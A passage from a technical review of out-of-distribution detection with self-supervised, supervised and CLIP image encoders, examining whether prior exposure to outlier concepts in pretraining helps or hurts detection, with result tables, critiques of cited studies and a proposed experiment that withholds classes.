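Both supervised encoders rejected familiar outliers more easily than unfamiliar ones, while all five self-supervised encoders rejected them less easily. Classification accuracy does not explain this difference, since several self-supervised encoders classified CIFAR-10 more accurately than the supervised encoder of the same architecture. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, MoCo v2's AUROC on ImageNet-30 was 49.23%, about chance.

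Miyai and colleagues explain the difference by how each kind of training arranges images. Supervised training pulls all images of a class together, so an outlier class seen in pretraining forms a tight group away from the ID regions. Self-supervised training does not force images of the same class together, so the outliers scatter and some land inside an ID region. Their support for this account is indirect. They illustrate it with a drawing of the decision boundaries and show that self-supervised models are overconfident on the familiar outliers. The account predicts this overconfidence, but other explanations might too.

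An earlier result from Fort and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned two Transformers on CIFAR-100, one pretrained with labels and the other pretrained without labels by DINO. They stopped fine-tuning the first early so that both had an accuracy of about 89%. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 93.05% for the model pretrained with labels and 88.78% for the DINO model.

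Changing the score helped some encoders. With CIFAR-10 as ID and ImageNet-30 as outliers, the energy score raised SwAV's AUROC from 81.05% to 84.88% but lowered MoCo v2's from 69.39% to 62.16%. DICE, which removes the contribution of less important features, reached 98.60% for SwAV and 86.80% for MoCo v2. Replacing the linear probe with a three-layer classifier gave 73.22% for MoCo v2, so the probe's simplicity was not the main problem.

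#### Separating the concept from the style

As a partial control for concept exposure, Miyai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with iNaturalist and SUN images. These look like ordinary ImageNet photographs but come from subsets chosen to exclude ImageNet-1k classes, so the encoders had seen this visual style but had not trained on these concepts as main subjects.

| Pretraining (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-30: familiar concepts and style | iNaturalist: familiar style only | SUN: familiar style only |
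|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.77 | 87.31 | 89.85 |
| BYOL | 86.02 | 83.63 | 88.40 |
| SwAV | 81.05 | 87.45 | 88.69 |
| MoCo v2 | 69.39 | 73.79 | 78.69 |

The supervised encoder lost six to eight points when the outliers' classes were new to it, which suggests that labels for those classes had helped. SwAV and MoCo v2 did better on the new classes, as expected if unlabelled exposure hurts, and BYOL's results were mixed. This is the study's clearest evidence that having seen a concept can either help or hinder rejecting it, but it is only suggestive, because plants and scenes may be easier or harder to tell from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

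Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 nearly removed the difference between training methods. On ImageNet-30, the supervised ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 97.09%, and MoCo v2 reached 93.04%, compared with its 69.39% with the probe. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to the network forgetting what it had learned about the outliers. Fine-tuning may instead have reshaped the features around the ID classes, as supervised pretraining does.

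### CLIP on familiar outliers

Miyai and colleagues then applied the same linear-probe test to CLIP. They reasoned that most natural photographs resemble something among CLIP's 400 million pretraining images, so they treated all five outlier sets as familiar. The OpenCLIP model in the next table was trained on LAION-2B.

| ID dataset | Encoder | ID accuracy | ImageNet-30 | ImageNet-20-O | iNaturalist | Places | SUN |
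|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised ResNet-50 | 90.73 | 95.77 | 94.96 | 87.31 | 89.21 | 89.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 87.92 | 61.06 | 63.66 | 68.65 | 68.46 | 65.92 |
| Caltech-101 | Supervised ResNet-50 | 95.20 | – | 97.52 | 91.57 | 92.91 | 93.22 |
| Caltech-101 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.60 | – | 86.37 | 73.23 | 79.87 | 80.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised ViT-B/16 | 80.32 | 93.42 | 95.08 | 84.78 | 81.75 | 81.91 |
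| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 82.39 | 68.04 | 69.90 | 71.66 | 61.41 | 61.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 83.05 | 73.54 | 79.04 | 80.06 | 73.34 | 73.05 |

CLIP did much worse than the supervised encoder in every comparison. With CIFAR-10 as ID and ImageNet-30 as outliers, the AUROC was 61.06% for CLIP and 95.77% for the supervised ResNet-50. Miyai and colleagues conclude that CLIP is vulnerable to familiar outliers for the same reason the self-supervised models are.

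The figures show that this detector fails, but they are weak evidence that exposure is the cause. The ImageNet encoders can be compared on familiar and unfamiliar outliers, but the table includes no outliers that are unfamiliar to CLIP. CLIP can therefore only be compared with another encoder, which differs from it in training data, training task and labels.

The supervised ResNet-50 had also seen the concepts in the ImageNet outliers, with labels. Its lead on ImageNet-30 could therefore mean that labelled exposure works better than captioned exposure. Labels cannot fully explain its lead, because CLIP also trails it by 19 to 24 points on iNaturalist, Places and SUN with CIFAR-10 as ID, and the ResNet-50 had no labels for most of the subjects in those datasets.

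OpenCLIP's results count against the simplest version of the claim, that more exposure does more harm. OpenCLIP trained on five times as many pairs as CLIP and did 5 to 12 points better on every outlier set. The data sources also differ, so this does not show that exposure helped, but if scattering were the only effect, more exposure should have made the results worse.

The result is also weak evidence about MCM, because the CLIP detector used no text. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that other CLIP-based detectors compare images with text, but they defend the linear probe as the usual choice when words cannot describe the classes. The choice of score matters too. In Ming and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1k, the softmax score on a linear probe did far worse than either the energy score or MCM. No later study appears to have repeated the familiar-outlier comparison with text matching, or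 with outliers that CLIP had demonstrably never seen.

### Nearest neighbours and blurry images

If familiar outliers land inside an ID region but far from any ID image, a distance score should detect them, so Miyai and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour score directly to the frozen features. With CIFAR-10 as ID and ImageNet-30 as outliers, MoCo v2's AUROC rose from 69.39% to 100%, and CLIP's rose from 61.06% to 98.87%. With CIFAR-100 as ID, CLIP's rose from 68.04% to 99.97%.

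These scores are suspiciously high. The pipeline enlarges CIFAR's images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels, which makes them blurry, whereas the ImageNet outliers are sharp photographs. A nearest-neighbour detector could reach 100% by separating blurry images from sharp ones, regardless of what they show. The unfamiliar sets, LSUN and iSUN, went through the same shrinking and enlarging as the ID images, so a detector can't use blur to tell them apart.

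The paper's other experiments allow two checks on this suspicion. The first keeps the blur on both sides, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as outliers:

| Pretraining (ResNet-50) | Softmax, CIFAR-100 outliers | Nearest neighbour, CIFAR-100 outliers | Nearest neighbour, ImageNet-30 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88.31 | 81.55 | 99.99 |
| BYOL | 86.64 | 83.83 | 99.99 |
| SwAV | 84.98 | 80.46 | 100.00 |
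| MoCo v2 | 84.84 | 76.97 | 100.00 |

Without a difference in sharpness, the nearest-neighbour score is far from perfect and does worse than the softmax score for all four encoders. Miyai and colleagues take this as evidence that features alone cannot identify unfamiliar outliers, and they recommend a score that combines features with the classifier's output. ViM, one such score, had an AUROC of about 90% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on ImageNet-30 with each encoder. But some CIFAR-100 classes are similar to CIFAR-10 classes, which may also have lowered the scores.

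The second check uses Caltech-101, a dataset of ordinary object photographs, as ID, and the ImageNet-20-O outliers differ much less from these images in sharpness. The nearest-neighbour score raised CLIP's AUROC only from 86.37% to 90.36%. It raised MoCo v2's from 85.36% to 96.36% and the supervised ResNet-50's from 97.52% to 97.93%. Distance still helps, particularly for MoCo v2, but the scores are no longer nearly perfect.

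CLIP's failure with the linear probe also depends partly on CIFAR. On ImageNet-20-O, CLIP trails the supervised ResNet-50 by 31 points when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset and by 11 when Caltech-101 is. A probe trained only on CIFAR's blurry images may behave erratically on sharp ones, which would widen the gap. The remaining 11 points may reflect prior exposure to the concepts, the training task, or something else.

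Nearest neighbours probably do not solve the problem for every encoder. On a larger benchmark, with ImageNet as ID, *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) compared three label-free scores, including nearest neighbours, on three self-supervised encoders. Results varied more between encoders than between scores. The same was true on microscope images of tissue, where two of the three encoders had been pretrained on such images and one on natural photographs. If distance scores made pretraining irrelevant, as the near-perfect CIFAR results suggest, the encoders should have performed much more similarly.

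### The same class with and without exposure

The ideal experiment would train one model with an outlier class and another without it, then compare how well they reject that class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) comes close, although the exposure happened during fine-tuning, not pretraining. It began as an audit of an OOD detector for scanned documents, with memos as the outliers. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance, so it tended to rate memos as more typical than the ID documents.

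The cause was a mistake in building the test. The model had trained on memos as one of its classes, and memos were also among the reference documents from which the detector learned what ID data look like. Balachandran removed the memos from both sets, retrained the model, and repeated the test with several scores.

| Score | Memos in the training and reference data | Memos deleted, model retrained |
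|---|---|---|
| Detector under audit | 32.6 | 91.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5 | 93.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.4 | 92.4 |
| Linear classifier given the outlier labels | 100.0 | 98.5 |

Training on the memos made them slightly easier to separate for a classifier given outlier labels, but much harder to reject for every detector without those labels. The table alone cannot show whether this added difficulty came from the model's training or from the reference data, since the deletion changed both.

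A second experiment helps separate the two. Balachandran took four image classifiers (two architectures, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and treated some of their training classes as outliers. In 20 tests, the detector's reference data included the outlier class. Another 20 matched tests used the same classifiers, which had still trained on the outlier class, but left that class out of the reference data. The warning sign was that a supervised classifier could separate the outlier class almost perfectly while the best ordinary detector stayed below 65%. This happened in 18 of the first 20 tests and in none of the matched ones.

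Detection therefore suffered mostly when the outlier class was in the reference data. A class that the network had learned with its own label remained detectable as long as the detector did not count it as normal. This fits the supervised results of Miyai and colleagues, where familiar outlier classes were easier to reject. CLIP differs from both cases because it was pretrained on images with captions instead of fixed class labels, and MCM's reference points are names instead of images. The findings on reference data also come from a single author's preprint on far smaller datasets. Still, they suggest that an outlier's presence in the pretraining data is much less harmful than its presence among the examples that define the ID classes.

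## What happens when the overlap with pretraining data is removed?

No published study appears to have withheld outlier classes from CLIP's pretraining data and then measured how well CLIP rejects them. In the closest work, researchers have retrained CLIP without images that resemble the test images, tested CLIP-style detectors on images that are rare on the web, and drawn the ID classes and the outliers from the same collection. The retraining experiments give the clearest evidence that exposure affects CLIP's performance, but they measured classification rather than outlier detection. The detection experiments mostly show how much harder the task becomes when outliers closely resemble the ID classes.

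### Removing images that resemble the test images

CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained models on sketches and paintings may come simply from very similar pictures in its training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) by removing such pictures and retraining CLIP.

They used LAION-400M, since outsiders cannot edit OpenAI's private data. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left about 200 million pairs, which cost less than a point of ImageNet accuracy. They then added ImageNet's own training images, captioned with their class names, and applied one rule to each test image t. They deleted a web image x if

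s(t, x) > max_z s(t, z)

where z runs over ImageNet's training images and s is the cosine similarity between image embeddings from an existing CLIP model. After this pruning, no test image has a closer match in the training data than it has in ImageNet.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the test image is a sketch of a dog and its closest match in ImageNet has a similarity of 0.55. A web sketch of another dog with a similarity of 0.80 would be removed, but a web sketch of a horse with a similarity of 0.50 would be kept.

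Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned the data separately for six ImageNet test sets, then for all six together, and trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch each time. The table shows classification accuracy in percent on the two test sets where it changed most and on ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and similar depictions.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
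|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million pairs plus ImageNet | None | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. The other four test sets consist of photographs. Pruning for each of them removed fewer than 400,000 images and barely changed accuracy.

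Similarity matters to some extent, since accuracy on a test set fell much faster when the team deleted the 50 to 150 million images most similar to it than when they deleted the same number at random. But the pruned CLIP model still classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, far more than similarity alone would predict. ImageNet-trained classifiers that are about 68% accurate on ordinary photographs typically classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches cannot explain most of CLIP's ability, and credited the scale and variety of its data.

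### Removing a whole style of image

The rule in the 2023 study left the horse sketch and millions of other drawings in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore set out to remove the entire style. The two studies share several researchers.

They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep the fine texture of real surfaces, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, simplify or flatten it. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the 200 million deduplicated images. They set the confidence threshold so that 98% of accepted labels were correct on validation images, and discarded images that fell below it. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million.

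The next table compares ViT-B/32 models trained on datasets of the same size. It shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions. The team first removed images of the wrong style from each test set.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
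| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random selection from LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Swapping 13 million renditions into the training set more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The swap didn't change the size of the dataset, so the renditions themselves must account for the gain. The random selection, which contained an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, did nearly as well. On most rendition test sets, models trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random selections of the same size, and this ratio held from 4 million to 57 million training images.

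At 98% precision, about a million of LAION-Natural's images could be ambiguous or renditions, so the true performance drop from never having seen a rendition may be slightly larger.

### Why the two conclusions differ

Unlike the 2023 study, which removed particular pictures, the 2024 study removed a style. The 2024 team ran its style classifiers on the 2023 data pruned for all six test sets and found that at least 6.4% of the images, more than 11 million, were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% in the unpruned data. A model trained on the pruned data could still learn what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from sketches of other things.

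The two studies also used different baselines. In 2023 the researchers compared the pruned model with what ImageNet-trained classifiers would achieve, which made its 44.8% on the sketches look remarkable. But ImageNet contains very few renditions, so the pruned model had seen many more drawings than the classifiers had. In 2024 they compared CLIP models trained with renditions to CLIP models trained on the same number of images without them.

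The results are compatible, but the later one corrects the interpretation of the earlier one. Near-copies of the test images contribute little, but other images in the same style contribute a great deal, so part of what the 2023 team attributed to scale and variety was domain exposure.

### What carries over to outlier detection

Both studies measured how well CLIP recognises ImageNet classes in different styles. Neither withheld a class from pretraining, so they tested the effects of image overlap and domain exposure but not of concept exposure.

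The finding on image overlap probably carries over to out-of-distribution detection. Removing the closest matches from the pretraining data and retraining made almost no difference to accuracy on the photographic test sets, which are more like the standard four outlier sets than sketches are. This is better evidence than OpenAI's duplicate check, which involved no retraining. Copies of outlier photographs are therefore unlikely to account for much of CLIP's performance.

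The finding on style matters less for the standard benchmarks, since nearly all their ID and outlier images are photographs. A CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural would have all the domain exposure these benchmarks require. Style matters more when CLIP is unfamiliar with the form of the ID images. If CLIP had seen no sketches, a sketch of a dog might not match "dog" clearly better than the other class names, and MCM would then wrongly reject it.

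It is harder to tell whether CLIP depends as heavily on having seen a class as on having seen a style. The sketch result makes this plausible, but detection may differ because a detector can reject an image of a wolf without being able to identify the animal.

Part of this could be tested without training new models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues released the models from the 2024 study, including one trained only on natural images and one trained with 13 million renditions. Anyone could run MCM on both, with ID classes and outliers drawn from ImageNet-R. The difference in detection performance would measure the effect of domain exposure, with the number of training images held constant.

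### Medical images

Another way to reduce exposure, without retraining, is to test on images that are rare on the web. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested image-text detectors on photographs of the retina, slides of lung tissue and chest X-rays. Each task had two ID classes, such as a normal retina and diabetic retinopathy, and the outliers were related diseases, such as glaucoma. They also used 300 ImageNet photographs as obvious outliers.

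For each kind of image they chose the model that classified the ID images best. FLAIR is a specialist in eye images and QuiltNet in tissue slides, while UniMedCLIP covers several kinds of medical image. The table gives AUROC. The longer prompts describe features such as the shape of a lesion and its location in the body, instead of only naming the class. (Ju and colleagues also counted ID diseases seen through a different kind of scanner as outliers. Those images still belong to the ID classes, so the table leaves them out.)

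| Model | Score | Related diseases | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Largest logit | 40.3 | 73.8 |
| FLAIR | MCM | 53.9 | 76.4 |
| FLAIR | MCM, longer prompts | 66.7 | 82.4 |
| UniMedCLIP | Largest logit | 44.0 | 47.2 |
| UniMedCLIP | MCM | 53.7 | 62.9 |
| UniMedCLIP | MCM, longer prompts | 71.1 | 35.1 |
| QuiltNet | Largest logit | 60.9 | 83.2 |
| QuiltNet | MCM | 55.9 | 51.9 |
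| QuiltNet | MCM, longer prompts | 63.0 | 59.3 |

MCM is barely better than chance on related diseases. With 300 ID images and 300 outliers, an AUROC near 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the results for FLAIR and UniMedCLIP are within two standard errors of chance. FLAIR separates the ID classes well, with an AUROC of 94.28%.

The longer prompts improved all three results by 7 to 17 points without changing the models' training data, which suggests that the reference text is part of the problem. Unfamiliar diseases are an unlikely explanation, since a model built specifically for retinal images was probably trained on many examples of glaucoma.

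The failures on ImageNet photographs also look like a problem with the score. With only two class names, as in the Waterbirds test, MCM ignores how poorly an image matches both. A photograph of a car that matches "normal" slightly better than "pneumonia" can therefore score higher than an X-ray that a radiologist would find ambiguous. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models assign nearly all natural images to a single class with high confidence. On QuiltNet, the largest logit, which reflects how strong the match is, reached 83.2%, compared with 51.9% for MCM.

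Ju and colleagues also tested a general web-trained model, which they call Meta CLIP. It failed to classify the in-distribution (ID) medical images but detected ImageNet photographs as outliers with an AUROC of 99%, even though the photographs were closer to its pretraining data than the medical images were. Detection was presumably easy because X-rays look very different from ordinary photographs.

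Medical images may appear in pretraining data too. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) looked for near-copies of benchmark images in PMC-OA, a collection of figures from open-access biomedical papers. In the SLAKE benchmark, 19.8% of the images had an extremely close match with one image encoder and 4.2% with another. In a second benchmark, the share was below 0.9%. Both are question-answering benchmarks, not the datasets in the detection study, but the results show that researchers have to check each dataset before assuming its images are rare on the web, and that the answer depends considerably on the encoder.

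### Satellite images, camera traps and new concepts

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tests CLIP ViT-B/16 on two other kinds of image that differ from typical web photographs: satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use (FMoW) and pictures from automatic wildlife cameras (iWildCam). In each dataset, a random half of the classes served as ID and the rest as outliers.

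On the satellite images, MCM had an AUROC of 52.8%, close to chance, and the best of nine CLIP-based detectors reached only 56.4%. CLIP classified 20% to 23% of the ID images correctly. This fits the exposure explanation, because audits of LAION found very few satellite pictures under the names of satellite classes. But the classes are also hard to tell apart from above, and Noda and colleagues did not include a vision-only detector, which could have shown how much of the difficulty comes from the images.

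The result was different on the wildlife camera images, where CLIP's accuracy was even lower, at 8% to 15%, yet MCM had an AUROC of 76.4%. This may be because the outliers include pictures with no animal, which should match every animal's name about equally badly. Training prompts on 16 labelled images per class raised accuracy to between 36% and 45% but lowered the AUROC to between 58% and 71%. Accuracy and detection are closely related among CLIP models trained on the same source, but evidently not every change that improves accuracy also improves detection.

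A more direct test would use concepts that appeared after a model's training data were collected, or that nobody has ever photographed. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled images for 560 phrases in seven categories, including concepts affected by the passage of time and fictional ones. They counted a concept as recognised if the cosine similarity between the image and its phrase exceeded a threshold. They set each model's threshold so that about 5% of 2,000 ordinary images exceeded it for at least one phrase.

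Across 37 image-text models, recognition on the full set of 30,752 images ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. Newer models were not consistently better. On a harder subset, the average rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 48.4% for those from 2022, then fell to 41.1%, and reached 52.4% for those from 2025. The 2021 figure is probably too low, because Luo and colleagues used one of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models to choose the subset, selecting images that matched their phrases poorly.

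Those results concern recognition by name, but MCM can reject an outlier without naming it. Running MCM on the time-related images would be useful, although some of them came from image generators, which were also trained on web images.

### Drawing the ID classes and the outliers from one collection

Noda and colleagues equalised exposure instead of removing it. They used ImageNet-X, which splits ImageNet-1k into 500 ID classes and 500 outlier classes. They grouped the classes under 558 parent categories from WordNet and divided each group between the two sides. For example, the dalmatian is an ID class and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is an outlier class. Each side has 25,000 images.

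OpenAI searched the web for the names of both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution classes. A detector that used only how often each class appeared in CLIP's pretraining data would score close to 50%, since there is no obvious reason for either group's classes to appear more often. All the images come from the same collection, and the two groups differ little in photographic style.

The next table shows the AUROC of six detectors. The easy outliers are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the hard outliers are SSB-hard and NINCO. Both groups use all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID. ImageNet-FS-X adds newly collected, stylised and corrupted versions of ImageNet images to both the ID and OOD sets of ImageNet-X. NegLabel, EOE and CLIPN use additional text to represent outliers, and NegPrompt uses 16 ID images per class to learn prompts that represent them.

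| Detector | Easy outliers | Hard outliers | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52 | 63.72 | 74.32 | 68.83 |
| GL-MCM | 92.08 | 67.43 | 75.36 | 70.79 |
| NegLabel | 94.83 | 70.44 | 72.15 | 68.50 |
| EOE | 93.11 | 67.85 | 77.07 | 71.76 |
| CLIPN | 93.76 | 82.51 | 77.08 | 69.81 |
| NegPrompt | 92.73 | 76.91 | 80.95 | 75.14 |

MCM's 74.32% on ImageNet-X is 16 points below the 90.77% that Ming and colleagues reported for the same CLIP model on the standard four outlier sets. The ImageNet-X score is still 24 points above chance, so CLIP can tell many of the classes apart even when both the in-distribution and the outlier classes were in its pretraining data.

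The closeness and number of the classes are a more likely cause of the 16-point drop than equal exposure. The outliers in ImageNet-X are much closer to the ID classes than plants and landscapes are. ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 also come from a single collection, yet MCM scored above 98% there. Those tasks had at most twenty ID classes, and their outliers were similar to the ID classes but not siblings of them.

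NegLabel lost the most, falling from the best result on the easy outliers to below MCM. It uses words chosen to be unlike the ID names, which match a landscape well but do little to help detect a Great Pyrenees as an outlier when the ID list includes other large dogs.

ImageNet-FS-X shows that style affects detection as well as classification. MCM lost another 5.5 points, and every other detector also did worse. Results were worst on the corrupted images, more than 20 points below those on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Detectors that use no training images performed similarly on the newly collected photographs and ImageNet-R's renditions. CLIP would be expected to handle renditions if its pretraining data contained millions of them, as LAION does, but nobody has run this test on a CLIP model pretrained without them.

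*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) keeps the source constant in a different way, by drawing its outliers from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1k, which were collected by the same procedure. The dataset excludes any broader or narrower category of an ID class, and people checked the remaining classes for visual ambiguity. With a CLIP ViT-H, MCM's lead over the relative Mahalanobis score shrank to almost nothing on this set. Text reference points may therefore help most when outliers also differ from ImageNet in source, though one dataset is not enough to establish a rule.

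The same study has no published vision-only results on ImageNet-X. Adding them would require choosing the encoder carefully, because one pretrained on ImageNet-1k has trained on the 500 outlier classes with their correct labels. A fairer baseline would be an encoder trained only on the 500 ID classes, or one trained without labels on a broad collection of images, such as DINOv2, although DINOv2's training data also include ImageNet.

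### Withholding the outlier classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO's 64 classes by whether ImageNet-21k contains them, which gives a rough comparison of outliers by pretraining exposure. Most models rejected the classes in ImageNet-21k more easily, as expected if exposure to labelled examples helps. However, models pretrained on ImageNet-21k were the best detectors in both groups, and the team urged caution because one group has 9 classes and the other 55.

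CLIP may instead do better on classes outside ImageNet-21k. With MCM, a large CLIP model accepted 55.8% of outliers from those classes. The larger CLIP model in the main NINCO results, probably the same one, accepted 67.1% over all 64 classes. If it is the same model, it was worse at rejecting the classes inside ImageNet-21k, whose names OpenAI had certainly searched for when collecting CLIP's training data. The comparison can't show why, because the two groups of classes also differ in difficulty.

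The closest thing to an experiment that withholds the overlapping classes uses three-dimensional shapes. In *OpenPatch*, Rabino, Alliegro and colleagues (2023) pretrained an encoder to classify about 47,000 shapes in 1,156 classes from the Objaverse collection. Each shape was a point cloud, a set of points on the object's surface. The ID examples were computer-generated models, and the test examples were scans of real objects. To rule out an advantage from earlier exposure, they repeated the pretraining without any class that was identical or related to a class in the detection test.

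| Score, after deletion of related classes | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 62.1 |
| Extreme value machine | 60.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.8 |
| OpenPatch | 67.1 |

OpenPatch compares parts of an object, such as the leg of a table, with parts of the ID examples. The extreme value machine fits a statistical model to distances between classes. Rabino and colleagues report that performance fell slightly after the deletion and attribute most of the drop to the smaller pretraining set. They did not delete the same number of shapes at random to test that explanation.

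A second limitation is that the deletion covered the ID classes as well as the outlier classes, so the result cannot show which of the two the encoder became worse at recognising. A small drop is still evidence against the idea that detection depends mainly on exposure, at least for an encoder that was trained on labelled shapes and performed modestly to begin with.

In his document experiments, Balachandran removed only the outlier class from the fine-tuning data. Besides memos, he held out three other document types in turn and trained five models for each. The Mahalanobis score had AUROCs of 86% to 94% on the four withheld types, so a detector can reject a class that was missing from its fine-tuning data. However, he did not remove these types from the pretraining data, which may have included all four.

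### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would combine elements of these studies by training two kinds of encoder on the same web images, one with captions and CLIP's loss, the other without captions, using self-supervision as in DINOv2. Some models of each kind would be trained without images of certain classes that are later used as outliers in the test. ImageNet-X is a convenient starting point because its 500 outlier classes have close neighbours among the ID classes.

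Removing a class completely is difficult. Udandarao and colleagues counted an image only if both its caption and the image itself matched the concept, so removing only those images would leave many examples behind. An image should instead be deleted if either its caption or the image itself matches. This also deletes some harmless images, so other images should replace them to keep the dataset the same size.

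The outlier classes should form two groups, A and B. One model would train without A and another without B, so that the same class could be compared with and without exposure. Suppose these were the resulting AUROCs (the figures are invented):

| Model | Outliers from group A | Outliers from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without group A | 70 | 82 |
| Trained without group B | 78 | 76 |

When models are compared on the same group, exposure raises AUROC by 8 points for group A and 6 for group B, an average of 7. Comparing the two groups within the first model would give 12 points, which overstates the effect because group B is easier.

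The experiment should include amounts of exposure between none and full, for example 10, 100 and 1,000 images per class. Spacing the amounts by equal multiples would show whether detection follows the same logarithmic trend as classification accuracy. Another variant would keep the images but remove the outliers' names from the captions, to separate exposure to the pictures from exposure to the words.

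Each model needs several scores, because familiarity can help one score and hurt another:

- MCM, with and without the outliers' names added;
- the nearest-neighbour score and the energy score on a linear probe, which work for both kinds of encoder;
- a classifier trained with the outlier labels, as an upper limit on what the features contain.

The three explanations predict different results. If exposure is the main cause of CLIP's advantage, withheld classes should become much harder to reject, and CLIP's lead on them over the encoder trained without captions, or over an ImageNet-trained one, should shrink or vanish. If the features are the main cause, withholding a few hundred classes from tens of millions of images should matter little, and the encoder trained without captions should match CLIP when both use the nearest-neighbour score. If language is the main cause, CLIP should still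 beat that encoder on the nearest-neighbour score, or MCM should beat the image-based scores on CLIP's encoder, even on the withheld classes.

The required compute looks manageable. Each kind of encoder needs nine training runs, one for a shared model with full exposure and eight for the two groups at four reduced levels of exposure. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 models on up to 57 million images in several days on one machine with four or eight A100 GPUs. At that pace, the eighteen runs for both kinds of encoder would take two to four months on a single machine, if self-supervised training takes about as long.

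Removing the overlapping classes would still leave some ambiguity. A model that has never seen a wolf may have learned most of what it needs from coyotes and huskies, and there is no clear point at which to stop deleting related classes. Running the experiment twice, once deleting only the class itself and once also deleting its WordNet relatives, would show how much the model relies on related concepts. The ID classes would have to stay in both versions, so with the dalmatian as ID and the Great Pyrenees as an outlier, the model would still train on many images of dogs.

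## Is "zero-shot" detection a test of genuine novelty?

In the CLIP literature, a "zero-shot" detector is given the names of a task's classes but no images of them. The term does not describe what the encoder saw in pretraining, so a good zero-shot result is not evidence that a detector can spot things new to the model. Whether that is a flaw depends on what counts as an outlier. Some researchers mean an image outside a list of classes, others mean something the model has never seen, and several papers use both meanings.

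### How the term came into use

In 2021, Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of both the ID classes and the outlier classes and called this "zero-shot outlier exposure". Outlier exposure was an existing technique that trains a detector on examples of known outliers. "Zero-shot" meant that CLIP received the outliers as class names and had no extra training on images from the ID or outlier datasets.

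Esmaeilpour and colleagues objected to supplying the outliers' names and presented their own detector, ZOC, as the first to perform zero-shot detection. Under their definition, the user supplies only the ID names. ZOC still needs additional training, because it generates candidate names with a text decoder trained on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

They also kept the older terms, calling the ID classes "seen" and all others "unseen". Those terms were accurate for a classifier trained from scratch, but in ZOC's main example the unseen class is "boat", which must have appeared many times in CLIP's pretraining data.

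In 2022, Ming and colleagues defined outliers relative to the task's classes, "not the data distribution during pre-training". They called their method, MCM, zero-shot because it involves no training on in-distribution samples. They also described it as "OOD-agnostic", which is correct in the sense that users don't have to anticipate the outliers, but CLIP's encoders may still hold a lot of information about them.

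The 2024 survey by Miyai and colleagues classifies a detector as zero-shot if it uses no ID images in training or at test time. Almost anything else is allowed. CLIPN qualifies even though its developers trained an additional text encoder on CC-3M, a set of about three million image-text pairs, and so do detectors that are given outlier names. The survey classifies LAPT as few-shot because, although it starts from only the ID class names, it uses them to find or generate training images.

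### When the class list and the training data come apart

An "outlier" can be an image of a class outside the task's label list or of a class the network has never seen. For a classifier trained from scratch on 100 classes, any class outside the list was also new to the network. With a pretrained model, the same photograph can be an outlier in one sense but not the other. In the following table, the task is to classify dog breeds, and a "new breed" is one that first appeared after the pretraining data were collected.

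| Photograph | On the class list? | Concept in the pretraining data? | Class-list definition | Novelty definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| Wolf | No | Yes | Reject | Accept |
| New breed, listed by the user | Yes | No | Accept | Reject |
| New breed, not listed | No | No | Reject | Reject |

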